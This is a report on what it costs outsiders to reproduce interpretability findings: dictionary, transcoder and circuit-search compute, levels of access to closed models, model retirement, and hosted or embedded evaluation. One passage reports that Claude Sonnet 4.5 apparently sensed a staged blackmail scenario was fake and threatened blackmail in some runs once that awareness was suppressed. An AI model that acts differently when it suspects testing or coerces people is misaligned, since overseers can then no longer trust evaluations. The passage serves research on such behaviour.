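Researchers who train dictionaries read the same activations many times, so they have more reason to store them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored each number in four bytes, and eight billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB (110 TB). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

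That may not hold for a checker who rents everything. Running a model forwards takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. This takes about 80 hours on an H100 and costs about $250. Storing 110 TB at an assumed $20 per terabyte costs $2,200 a month. A month of storage would be cheaper only if the computation ran more than about nine times slower. Lieberum and colleagues say that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure, and a company with its own disks pays far less than $20. For an outsider, publishing the list of training tokens makes more sense than publishing the activations.

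### Rerunning one finding

Running Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 does in about a second. An intervention experiment needs a second run with the patch. Loading the model, moving data and writing files take much longer than the arithmetic. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), extracting 210,000 activations from the tiny Pythia-70M took about 40 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, though the arithmetic alone would have taken a fraction of a second. A checker can expect a rerun to take minutes and cost well under a dollar.

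Using a finished dictionary also takes little compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100 to train a dictionary for a language model and 10 minutes to evaluate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-evaluated public dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using at most 150,000 activations per dictionary. The Gemma dictionaries were trained on billions.

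In their work on Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for the Qwen models, the researchers also ran into a problem that faster hardware can't solve. Qwen Scope's developers had filtered out activations with very large norms but did not specify the cutoff. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each attempt takes little computing, but none can show which cutoff the developers used.

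At this scale, the main expense is the checker's own time, which came to about two hours per project in the MechEvalAgent study.

### Retraining the dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, taking 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so training one dictionary takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours, excluding the time needed to produce the activations.

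A checker can train on less text. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the comparison dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B each trained on 12,207 batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 50 million tokens, which is 1/160 of 8 billion. But Ghosh and colleagues showed that a dictionary trained on so little text misses most of the features that a longer run finds, so if the agent's feature is missing, that is weak evidence against the finding.

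One retrained dictionary is often not enough. A proper search for the legal-citation feature needs six, which would take six days on one A100 at 24 hours each. Evaluating the file the agent already has takes 10 minutes.

Developers can save checkers some of this computation by releasing dictionaries trained from several random seeds. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. At four layers of each model, they include versions trained from other seeds, for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. A checker can download these to test whether a feature found with that combination depends on the seed, but still has to train new dictionaries for any other combination.

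The compute needed rises much faster for dictionaries that cover several layers at once. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the running total at one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of the feedforward networks in that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these transcoders to trace how features in different layers influence each other. Each feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

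Suppose a checker wants one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B:

- Each feature reads at one layer and writes to 13.5 layers on average, so the transcoder has 2 million × 14.5 × 2,304, or about 67 billion, parameters.
- Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a billion tokens, that is 4 × 10²⁰ operations.
- An H100 at half speed needs about 220 hours, which costs about $670.

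For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the same calculation gives about 4,000 hours and $12,000. The subject model is only 3.5 times larger, but the cost is 18 times larger because the model is wider and has more layers, and the example uses more features and text. McDougall and colleagues reduced the number of operations by computing only with active features, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters).

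### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Google has published the most about the cost of a large collection. Gemma Scope (2024) used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, according to Lieberum and colleagues, and about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 20% is about 35,000 hours on an H100, or roughly $100,000 at $3 an hour. Storing Gemma Scope's 20 PiB of activations at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $450,000 a month.

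| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary (2024) | Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some of 27B | Every layer of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | One layer | One layer |
| Largest dictionary | About 1 million features | About 1 million features | 16 million features | 34 million features |
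| Stored activations | About 20 PiB | About 110 petabytes | No figure announced | No figure announced |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion | No figure announced | No figure announced |
| Computing | Over 20% of GPT-3's | No figure announced | No figure announced | No figure announced |
| Dictionary weights | Public | Public | Private | Private |

The storage and parameter figures in the second column come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The collection stored about five times as much data as the first.

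*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes training the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's width, so the size of the activations isn't public. If stored at two bytes per number, they would take up 80 TB for every 1,000 dimensions of width.

Gao and colleagues also found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. Each token passes through every feature, so without shortcuts the total number of operations grows as n × n^0.65 = n^1.65. Ten times as many features would need about 45 times as much computing.

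These dictionaries capture only some of what the models represent. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full account of a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features". By the same formula, a dictionary of a billion features would need about 900 times the computing of the one with 16 million, though that extrapolates far beyond the measured range, and Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break eventually. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that finding a full set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet would take vastly more computing than training the model did. According to Gao and colleagues, only about 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary fired in a long test, so much of the computing went into features that did nothing.

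A claim that a frontier model has no feature for some concept is therefore the most expensive kind to check independently. Someone inside the company can check a claim about one known feature as cheaply as they could on Gemma.

### Models that don't fit on one machine

The largest model in Gemma Scope 2 is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose weights take 54 GB at two bytes per parameter and fit on one H100. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open models, was released in January 2026 and has about one trillion parameters. Its weights take about 2 TB at the same precision, and holding them takes at least 25 H100s. Providers usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so a checker would need four machines, at $96 an hour in total.

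Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of them have to be available. The arithmetic for the finding on 100,000 tokens would take about 13 seconds on one H100. Nearly all the rental time goes to downloading 2 TB, which takes over half an hour at 1 GB per second, and to installing the software and fixing crashes, which can take an afternoon. Four hours on the four machines would cost about $380.

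Storing the weights with fewer bits per number reduces the memory they need. At four bits, they take about 0.5 TB and fit on one machine with eight H100s. But the rounding changes the activations, so a checker re-executing a finding has to use the same format as the agent. The precision recorded in the manifest can therefore determine whether a rerun needs one machine or four.

Software is another obstacle. When a model runs on many GPUs, each GPU may hold only a slice of an activation. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), with the 4 on one GPU and the 3 on another, and a feature's encoder weights are (0.5, 1). The first GPU computes 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the second computes 3 × 1 = 3, but the program has to add the two results to get the feature's strength of 5. To remove the feature, each GPU then has to subtract its part of the feature's direction before the next layer starts. Ordinary serving software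 does none of this, and it discards activations once the next layer has used them.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads and steers activations while the model runs across several GPUs. It works for Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters, but Kimi K2.5 is 14 times that size. Google's researchers recorded activations from a model with 27 billion parameters, so the paper's introduction goes too far in calling this work "effectively not possible" for large language models without such a system. A checker who uses a different system from the agent's should expect small rounding differences.

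A checker who is willing to wait can rerun a finding about fixed text without the cluster. The program can run all 1,000 prompts through the first layer together, then delete that layer's weights, load the second layer from disk, and continue this way through the model. The experiment then reads the 2 TB of weights only once, which takes about seven minutes at 5 GB per second. The clean and patched versions can run in the same pass, and the activations carried between layers take only about 1.4 GB. The checker may have to write the loading code, but one or two GPUs and a large disk are enough.

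This is too slow for findings about text that the model generates, because each new token requires another pass through all the weights, and 500 tokens would take more than two days. If the agent stores the generated tokens, the checker can treat them as fixed text. On a model of this size, the stored tokens shorten a rerun more than any other entry in the manifest does.

Few public dictionaries exist for models this large, so the agent would probably have to train its own on a cluster. A checker would have to repeat that work if the agent didn't share the file. For Kimi K2.5, which has a width of 7,168, a dictionary of 131,000 features takes about 7.5 GB at 32-bit precision, less than half a percent of what the checker has to download for the model.

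### Searching for a circuit

Searching for a circuit edge by edge also takes much more computing as models grow. Gemma 2 27B, with 46 layers of 32 heads, has about 3.3 million edges, counted the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491. Each edge still needs two runs per prompt, and each run takes about 200 times as much computing as on GPT-2 small. The full search takes about four hours on an H100 for one prompt of 20 tokens, and would take about 400 hours and $1,200 for 100 prompts.

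That search is feasible once, but an agent that tries several settings, as Méloux and colleagues did, repeats much of it. EAP avoids most of the computation by scoring all the edges from a few runs per prompt, but a checker who finds a different circuit may need exact scores for the disputed edges. Testing 50 of them takes 100 runs per prompt instead of 6.6 million.

When the nodes of a circuit are dictionary features, the search also needs a dictionary at every site it covers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses fewer dictionaries by placing them only on the residual stream at some of the layers. The open-source *circuit-tracer* uses existing transcoders to build a graph of influences between features, and lets the user change a feature to test whether the output responds as the graph predicts. Neuronpedia lists public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma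 2 2B, so a checker working on those models can skip the 220 hours of training in the earlier example.

A checker who has the agent's list of edges doesn't have to repeat the search. Measuring how well the proposed circuit reproduces the model's answers takes a few runs per prompt. On Gemma 2 27B, that takes minutes, compared with 400 hours for the search.

### Repeating the agent's investigation

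A fresh investigation costs whatever the research agent's provider charges for its model calls. The bill grows quickly as a session gets longer, because the model processes the whole conversation again with every call. Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and results, and each call adds 1,500 more. Over 14 calls, about the average per component for Haklay and colleagues' agent, the model reads about 207,000 tokens, although the final conversation is about 26,000 tokens long. If the model also writes 500 tokens per call, and we assume prices of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, analyzing one attention head costs about $3.60. Analyzing the 18 heads of the name-choosing circuit costs about $65, and running each analysis three times, as Haklay and colleagues did, costs about $195. Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, which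 would lower these figures.

The patches that the agent requests on GPT-2 small cost almost nothing compared with running the agent. Re-execution needs no research agent, so it saves nearly all of the original cost when the subject model is small.

Open-ended work costs more. R&D World reported that the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had a budget of $3,000. Repeating an investigation also means paying for a new set of failures, and failures took most of the money in the RE-Bench runs. Measuring how much an agent's conclusions vary requires several repetitions, so it could cost tens of thousands of dollars even when the subject model is small.

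### Where computing is the obstacle

The table brings the estimates together, at $3 an hour for an H100.

| Check | Rough requirement | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One finding on Gemma 2 2B, with its dictionary and prompts | Minutes on one GPU | Under $1 |
| One finding on Kimi K2.5, with its dictionary and prompts | Four hours on 32 H100s | $380 |
| One new dictionary of ordinary size | About a day on one A100 | Under $100 |
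| One new cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | 4,000 hours on an H100 | $12,000 |
| Exact search of every edge in Gemma 2 27B, 100 prompts | 400 hours on an H100 | $1,200 |
| A new collection as large as Gemma Scope | 35,000 hours on an H100, and 20 PiB of storage | $100,000 plus storage |
| One fresh investigation by an agent | Model calls and experiments | Tens of dollars to $3,000 |

Most academic groups could afford the first three. Cost becomes a barrier when a checker has to train many dictionaries, cover many layers or search exhaustively. In each of these cases the agent has already produced a result that fits in a file, and a checker who receives the file avoids most of the cost. A checker on a tight budget can also run smaller checks, such as testing fewer passages, as long as the subject model and dictionary stay the same.

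The agent's operator has little incentive to upload the dictionary, because the report looks the same either way. Uploading it takes almost no computing, but keeping it private makes the finding hundreds of times more expensive to test. All of these cost estimates also assume that the checker can download the subject model, which is impossible at any price when the company keeps the weights closed.

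## What can outsiders rerun when the model's weights are closed?

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still let outsiders use the model, and the form of access determines which findings they can check. Auditors usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define grey-box differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, system prompts and tool-call records of a product built on someone else's model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for a partial view inside the network, such as activations or sampling probabilities. Someone with only the logs could audit a research agent's search but couldn't recompute activations, so interpretability needs finer levels than these three.

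### Five levels of access

Suppose the developer of the invented model open-2b had kept its weights private. The finding is still that feature 7203 fires at the volume number in 400 of 1,000 passages, and that removing it in those passages lowers the average probability of " U" from 0.62 to 0.42.

A checker who can see only the model's text output can send each passage up to the volume number, ask for one more token and count how often it is " U". Six requests for each of the 400 passages would put the average within about 0.02 of the true value 95% of the time. The checker can't reproduce the 0.42 or the 40%, because they can't remove a feature or read its strength. Chat services also wrap the user's text in formatting and sometimes in hidden instructions, so the model's input may not match the tokens listed in the manifest.

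*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum any auditor should have, because queries are easy to repeat and the answers show how the system behaves in practice. Query access suits an audit of behaviour, but it is less suited to checking an interpretability finding, which is about the cause of the behaviour. Two networks with different mechanisms can produce the same text.

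If the checker can see output probabilities, one request per passage replaces repeated sampling. The checker can then reproduce the 0.62 with 400 requests, apart from rounding, and measure how the probability changes with the wording of the citation. These results are still evidence only about the unmodified model.

A developer can also let outsiders steer a feature by choosing its number and a strength. If the service can subtract the feature's contribution at the volume number, the checker could reproduce the 0.42 and compare feature 7203 with random features. Adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction at every token is a different experiment. The checker also has to trust that the service uses the right direction for feature 7203, and can't train a new dictionary to see whether the feature appears again.

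With hosted access to activations, the checker's code runs on the developer's computers. It can read and change activations but can't copy the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access. The checker can re-execute the whole manifest and train another dictionary. If the service also computes gradients, the checker can search for circuits with EAP. But outsiders can't hash the weights file, so the checker has to trust the developer about which model is running.

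A checker needs the full weights to confirm their hash, work offline and repeat the experiment years later. Even full weights aren't enough to check some claims. For example, testing what post-training changed also requires the model from before post-training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors with white-box access typically don't see the training data.

| Access | What the model outputs | When a feature fires | What removing a feature does | Whether the model lacks a feature |
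|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Re-execution by sampling; replication on new text | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
| Output probabilities | Re-execution and replication | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |
| Steering named features | Depends on whether the service returns probabilities | Testable only if the service reports strengths | Re-execution; replication on new text | Not testable |
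| Hosted activations | Re-execution and replication | Re-execution and replication | Re-execution and replication | Replication with new dictionaries |
| Full weights | The same, with proof of which model ran | The same | The same | The same |

### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. They then changed some of the features in Haiku to test predictions based on the graphs.

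Outsiders got Haiku's graphs but not its weights or transcoder. *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes browsing the graphs on Neuronpedia. As with a file of stored activations, readers can inspect a published graph but can't recompute it. They can check whether a paper's summary leaves out strong connections, but they can't repeat the interventions.

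Outsiders who can only exchange text with a model can check only part of some findings. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), recall that when a user asks Haiku how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it reached the answer. An outsider could have asked Haiku for the explanation, but would have needed its activations to check how it reached the answer.

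Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library, which draws these graphs for open models. Participants in the company's Fellows program led the work with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. Anthropic used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also published graphs it had not analysed so that others could work on them. Neuronpedia later listed support for cross-layer transcoders in version 0.2.0, and version 0.3.1 extended tracing to Gemma 3 on Neuronpedia.

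The package described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* includes a tutorial that replicates findings from Lindsey and colleagues, and it runs on free GPUs. The tutorial shows examples that worked, but not how many of the findings on Haiku were tried on a small open model and failed to appear.

### Words that Claude is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) released more with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but again nothing that lets an outsider inspect the internals of the models they studied. They report that Claude holds a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, reason with and change on request. They ran most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6.

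Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ it computes a matrix of average effects:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative shows how a small change in the earlier activation moves the later one. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts, so that it captures a general tendency and not the use of the activation in one sentence. The lens then reads an activation h with

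lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The lens doesn't learn from random starting weights as a dictionary does, so a checker with the model and the same prompts would get the same lens, apart from rounding.

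Each token has its own direction in the activation, and the researchers can swap the activation's components along two of these directions. For example, if the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap turns the activation (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes such a swap on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider.

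Gurnee and colleagues also split their representation of each concept into a part that these word directions account for and a remainder. The first part was only 6–7% of the variance in the median case. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The release contains code for computing and applying the lens, the raw prompts for the experiments in the main text, and a demonstration on open models at Neuronpedia. Readers can also browse many of Claude's readouts in interactive figures. The release does not include Claude's weights, activations or lens matrices, or the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that the team trained for some of the experiments. An outsider therefore has the prompts and the method but cannot apply the lens to Claude. With text access, they could confirm that Sonnet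 4.5 answers 8, but that answer is not in dispute.

### Automated researchers on open and closed models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The study covered training methods rather than model internals, but it shows how much the choice of subject model matters for rerunning an agent's work. The main experiments used five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B.

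Anthropic released the software that ran the agents, as it had for its earlier study of automated researchers. The report names the benchmarks and gives the seed used to draw the general-ability questions. It also includes a full example of the "mini-papers" in which agents described each method before training. A monitoring model rejected any mini-paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the run. With a mini-paper, an outsider could retrain one of the open models in about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.

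The behavioural audit scores are harder to repeat than the training because the audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to hold the test conversations and to grade them. Anthropic promises to keep that model available only until February 17, 2027. After that, an outsider might still have the retrained Gemma model but not the grader that produced its published score. The benchmarks that use fixed rules don't have this problem.

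In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. The best data closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's original safety score and a perfect one, and the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Outsiders never had access to the checkpoint, so only Anthropic can measure its original score. Outsiders can audit the released model while it remains available, but they can't calculate the 72% without that original score.

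| | Circuit tracing (2025) | Gurnee and colleagues (2026) | Chen and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Library for open models | Library for the lens | Software that ran the agents |
| Prompts or data | Prompts shown with the graphs | Raw prompt files | Benchmarks, test settings and an example method |
| Results from closed models | Attribution graphs | Lens readouts in figures | Audit scores |
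| Dictionaries or lenses for Claude | None | None | Not needed |
| Subject weights | Closed | Closed | Public, except the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint |
| What an outsider can repeat | The method, on open models | The method, on open models | The training, on the original open models |

### Trying the method on an open model

In the first two cases, outsiders can instead run the published method on a model with public weights. This tests whether the method works outside the company's own software and models. It can't show that the company's claim about Claude is correct, because none of the experiments are run on Claude.

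Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes the most detailed attempt of this kind in his part of the external commentary on the lens paper. Anthropic had shared a draft in advance. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and wrote new test questions suited to that model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
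|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Finding a group of middle layers that behave alike | Similar pattern, but less clean |
| Telling the model to think of something while it copies text | Moderate success |
| Reading intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Reading associations | Low scores, which the team attributes to a dataset with only one accepted answer |
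| Two-step factual questions | Apparent effect, but a simpler explanation fits |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims. The detailed results support the claim that readable intermediate concepts exist, but they are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. The team cleanly replicated two of the six kinds of test in the last four rows.

To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then look up "Paris". A simpler explanation is that it has one general direction for French things that points towards both words. If the model works in two steps, swapping "France" should work better than swapping "Paris" in the layers between the steps. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate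 step, so the test doesn't support two separate steps there. Nanda's best guess is that the questions were too easy.

Testing that guess would mean running the same questions on Claude with access to its activations, which outsiders don't have. They therefore can't tell whether the difference came from an error in the new code, unsuitable questions, a real difference between the models, or a mistake in the original work. The failures on poetry and arithmetic are ambiguous for the same reason, and Nanda himself suggests experimenter error or a weaker model as possible causes.

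A failed rerun on an open model is especially hard to interpret when that model is less capable than the original. Qwen 3.6 27B is weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models were usually better at holding a concept in mind on request, so a weaker effect on a smaller open model would be expected even if the claim about Claude is right. The replacement has to be able to do the task, so Nanda recommends choosing questions that the open model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Some claims can't be checked on any open model. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" in Sonnet 4.5's activations when it read a staged blackmail scenario, and turning off these words made it threaten blackmail in some runs. Rerunning the experiment on a model that never suspects the test, or that blackmails from the start, wouldn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 does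 this.

A success on an open model still rules out that the method works only because of a quirk in the company's code, and it makes the claim about Claude more plausible. How much more plausible depends on how similar the two models are, which outsiders can't measure.

Other people have also rebuilt the lens. *JLence* was written from scratch, runs on a laptop-class Apple processor and covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its developer checked the matrix against small numerical changes to the activations and found agreement within about 1–2%. That test catches errors in the calculus but doesn't show whether the lens reads a model's thoughts. According to the project's notes, no public code exists, but Anthropic has released code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model in an explanation for general readers.

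A coding agent given the paper could do much of this work. Nanda reports that one replicated the lens "pretty well", though he advises checking its results by hand. His team also built a rough lens for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, so many outsiders can now use the method. On Qwen, the team reported a new finding that certain Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model reads them. Because Qwen's weights are public, anyone can rerun that experiment directly.

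### When the company withdraws the model

Text access, the weakest level, is also temporary. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. The dates below apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service have separate schedules, so a model retired from Anthropic's platforms may remain available there for a while.

| Model | Role in published interpretability work | Retirement |
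|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Subject of Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries | July 21, 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Subject of the March 2025 circuit-tracing papers | February 19, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Research agent that studied head 9.9 in Haklay and colleagues' work (March 2026) | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Main subject for Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) | November 30, 2026 |
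| Claude Opus 4.5 | Further subject for Gurnee and colleagues | Scheduled for January 22, 2027 |

Sonnet 4.5 became unavailable less than five months after the lens paper. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as active, but it had promised to keep Haiku 4.5 available only until October 15, 2026.

Interface changes can also break a rerun while the model stays available. Anthropic rejects any request that sets the temperature or either of two related sampling controls, starting with the interface version dated October 21, 2026. Older versions already rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A published script that sets the temperature to zero fails on the new version until someone edits it. Anthropic advises users to guide the model through the prompt instead, but this doesn't stop the random sampling. Someone rerunning the experiment then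 needs many requests to measure what one request at temperature zero would have shown approximately.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date. Claude Opus 3 is so far the one exception to its usual practice. According to Anthropic, the model went through the full retirement process on January 5, 2026, but it remains available to paying users, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports. Those users can read only the model's text, so they can't inspect its activations.

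The promise also doesn't cover everything needed for reruns inside the company. An early training checkpoint, such as the one in the Opus 4.8 experiment, is not a public release and may not count as a model in significant internal use. Preserved weights are enough to rebuild a lens but not an attribution graph. The Haiku graphs depend on a particular transcoder, so Anthropic's researchers could repeat those experiments only if they had also kept the transcoder file.

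### The reasons for keeping weights and dictionaries private

Developers generally withhold weights because anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals, and nobody can take the weights back once they have spread. Competitors could also use them to copy the product without paying to develop it.

A dictionary or lens from a closed model discloses much less than the weights would, but it still discloses something. The matrix J_ℓ has one row and one column for each number in an activation, so its size reveals the model's width, which some developers keep secret. At the last layer, the lens directions for the tokens are the rows of W_U, up to a scale factor, and W_U is part of the weights. A developer could publish J_ℓ for the middle layers without W_U, but outsiders couldn't do much with it without activations to apply it to. Releasing the dictionary alone would therefore help a checker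 far less than it does for an open model.

Critics reply that a checker doesn't need a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* presents hosted access as a way to run nearly any test while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hosted access addresses the risk of leaks better than the risk of misuse, since a user who can edit activations can also suppress the features behind a refusal. The developer would still have to choose who gets access and monitor what they do.

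Evaluators who ask for more access don't always ask for enough to rerun an interpretability experiment, because they have other aims. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and ties them to the wording on "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under its proposal, black-box access with minimal information may be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. An evaluator with that level of access could usefully test what the model can do but couldn't repeat an activation patching experiment.

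Anthropic says it retires old models because of the cost of serving them. That doesn't explain keeping their weights private, because publishing the weights would avoid nearly all of that cost. The competitive reason for secrecy also weakens as a model ages. The risk of misuse lasts longer, but it also shrinks once openly available models can do everything the retired one could.

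## What can stand in for a rerun that outsiders cannot do?

A company that won't release a model's weights can still let outsiders check a finding about the model. It can run their code on its own machines, bring reviewers into the company, attach a proof to each computation, or redo a sample of experiments that an outsider picks. The outsider still has to trust someone in every case, but who that is depends on the method.

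### Running the outsider's code on someone else's machine

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this for open models. It is a research service, supported by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes how it works together with the NNsight library. If NDIF hosted the invented model open-2b, a checker could test the removal of feature 7203 as follows:

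1. On a laptop, the checker writes NNsight code that runs a passage, subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 12 and keeps the probability of " U".
2. NNsight doesn't run the model. It turns the code into a graph of operations, showing which steps depend on which, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF's servers run the model and make the subtraction when the activation at layer 12 is ready.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the checker asked to keep, which here means one probability.

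Running 400 passages with and without the feature produces 800 numbers, or about 3 KB. On a model the size of Kimi K2.5, the checker would not have to download the weights or rent a cluster, because many users share one loaded copy.

A matching result from NDIF supports the finding as strongly as a rerun on the checker's own GPU would, if NDIF has loaded the stated revision at the stated precision. The weights are public, so a sceptic can check this by running a few passages elsewhere and comparing the results. NDIF's software is also public, so another institution could host the same model.

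Neither safeguard works for a closed model, because nobody outside the company has a second copy to compare. Unlike NDIF, the owner would also have to limit what leaves the server, because code that can read any value inside a model can also copy its weights. If the owner allowed 1,000 numbers per experiment and 100 experiments a day, copying a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 740 years. The service would also have to return only summary values, such as probabilities and feature strengths, because the length of a whole activation reveals the model's width. Outsiders could still re-execute most findings about one feature under these limits, but they couldn't train a new dictionary unless the training also took place on the company's servers.

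The nearest arrangement for closed models brings the outsider into the company along with the outsider's code.

### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI accepted "editorial independence" for them a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI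 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table takes Anthropic's terms from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It takes OpenAI's terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them at length.

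| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware and roughly the system access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no model architecture or customer data |
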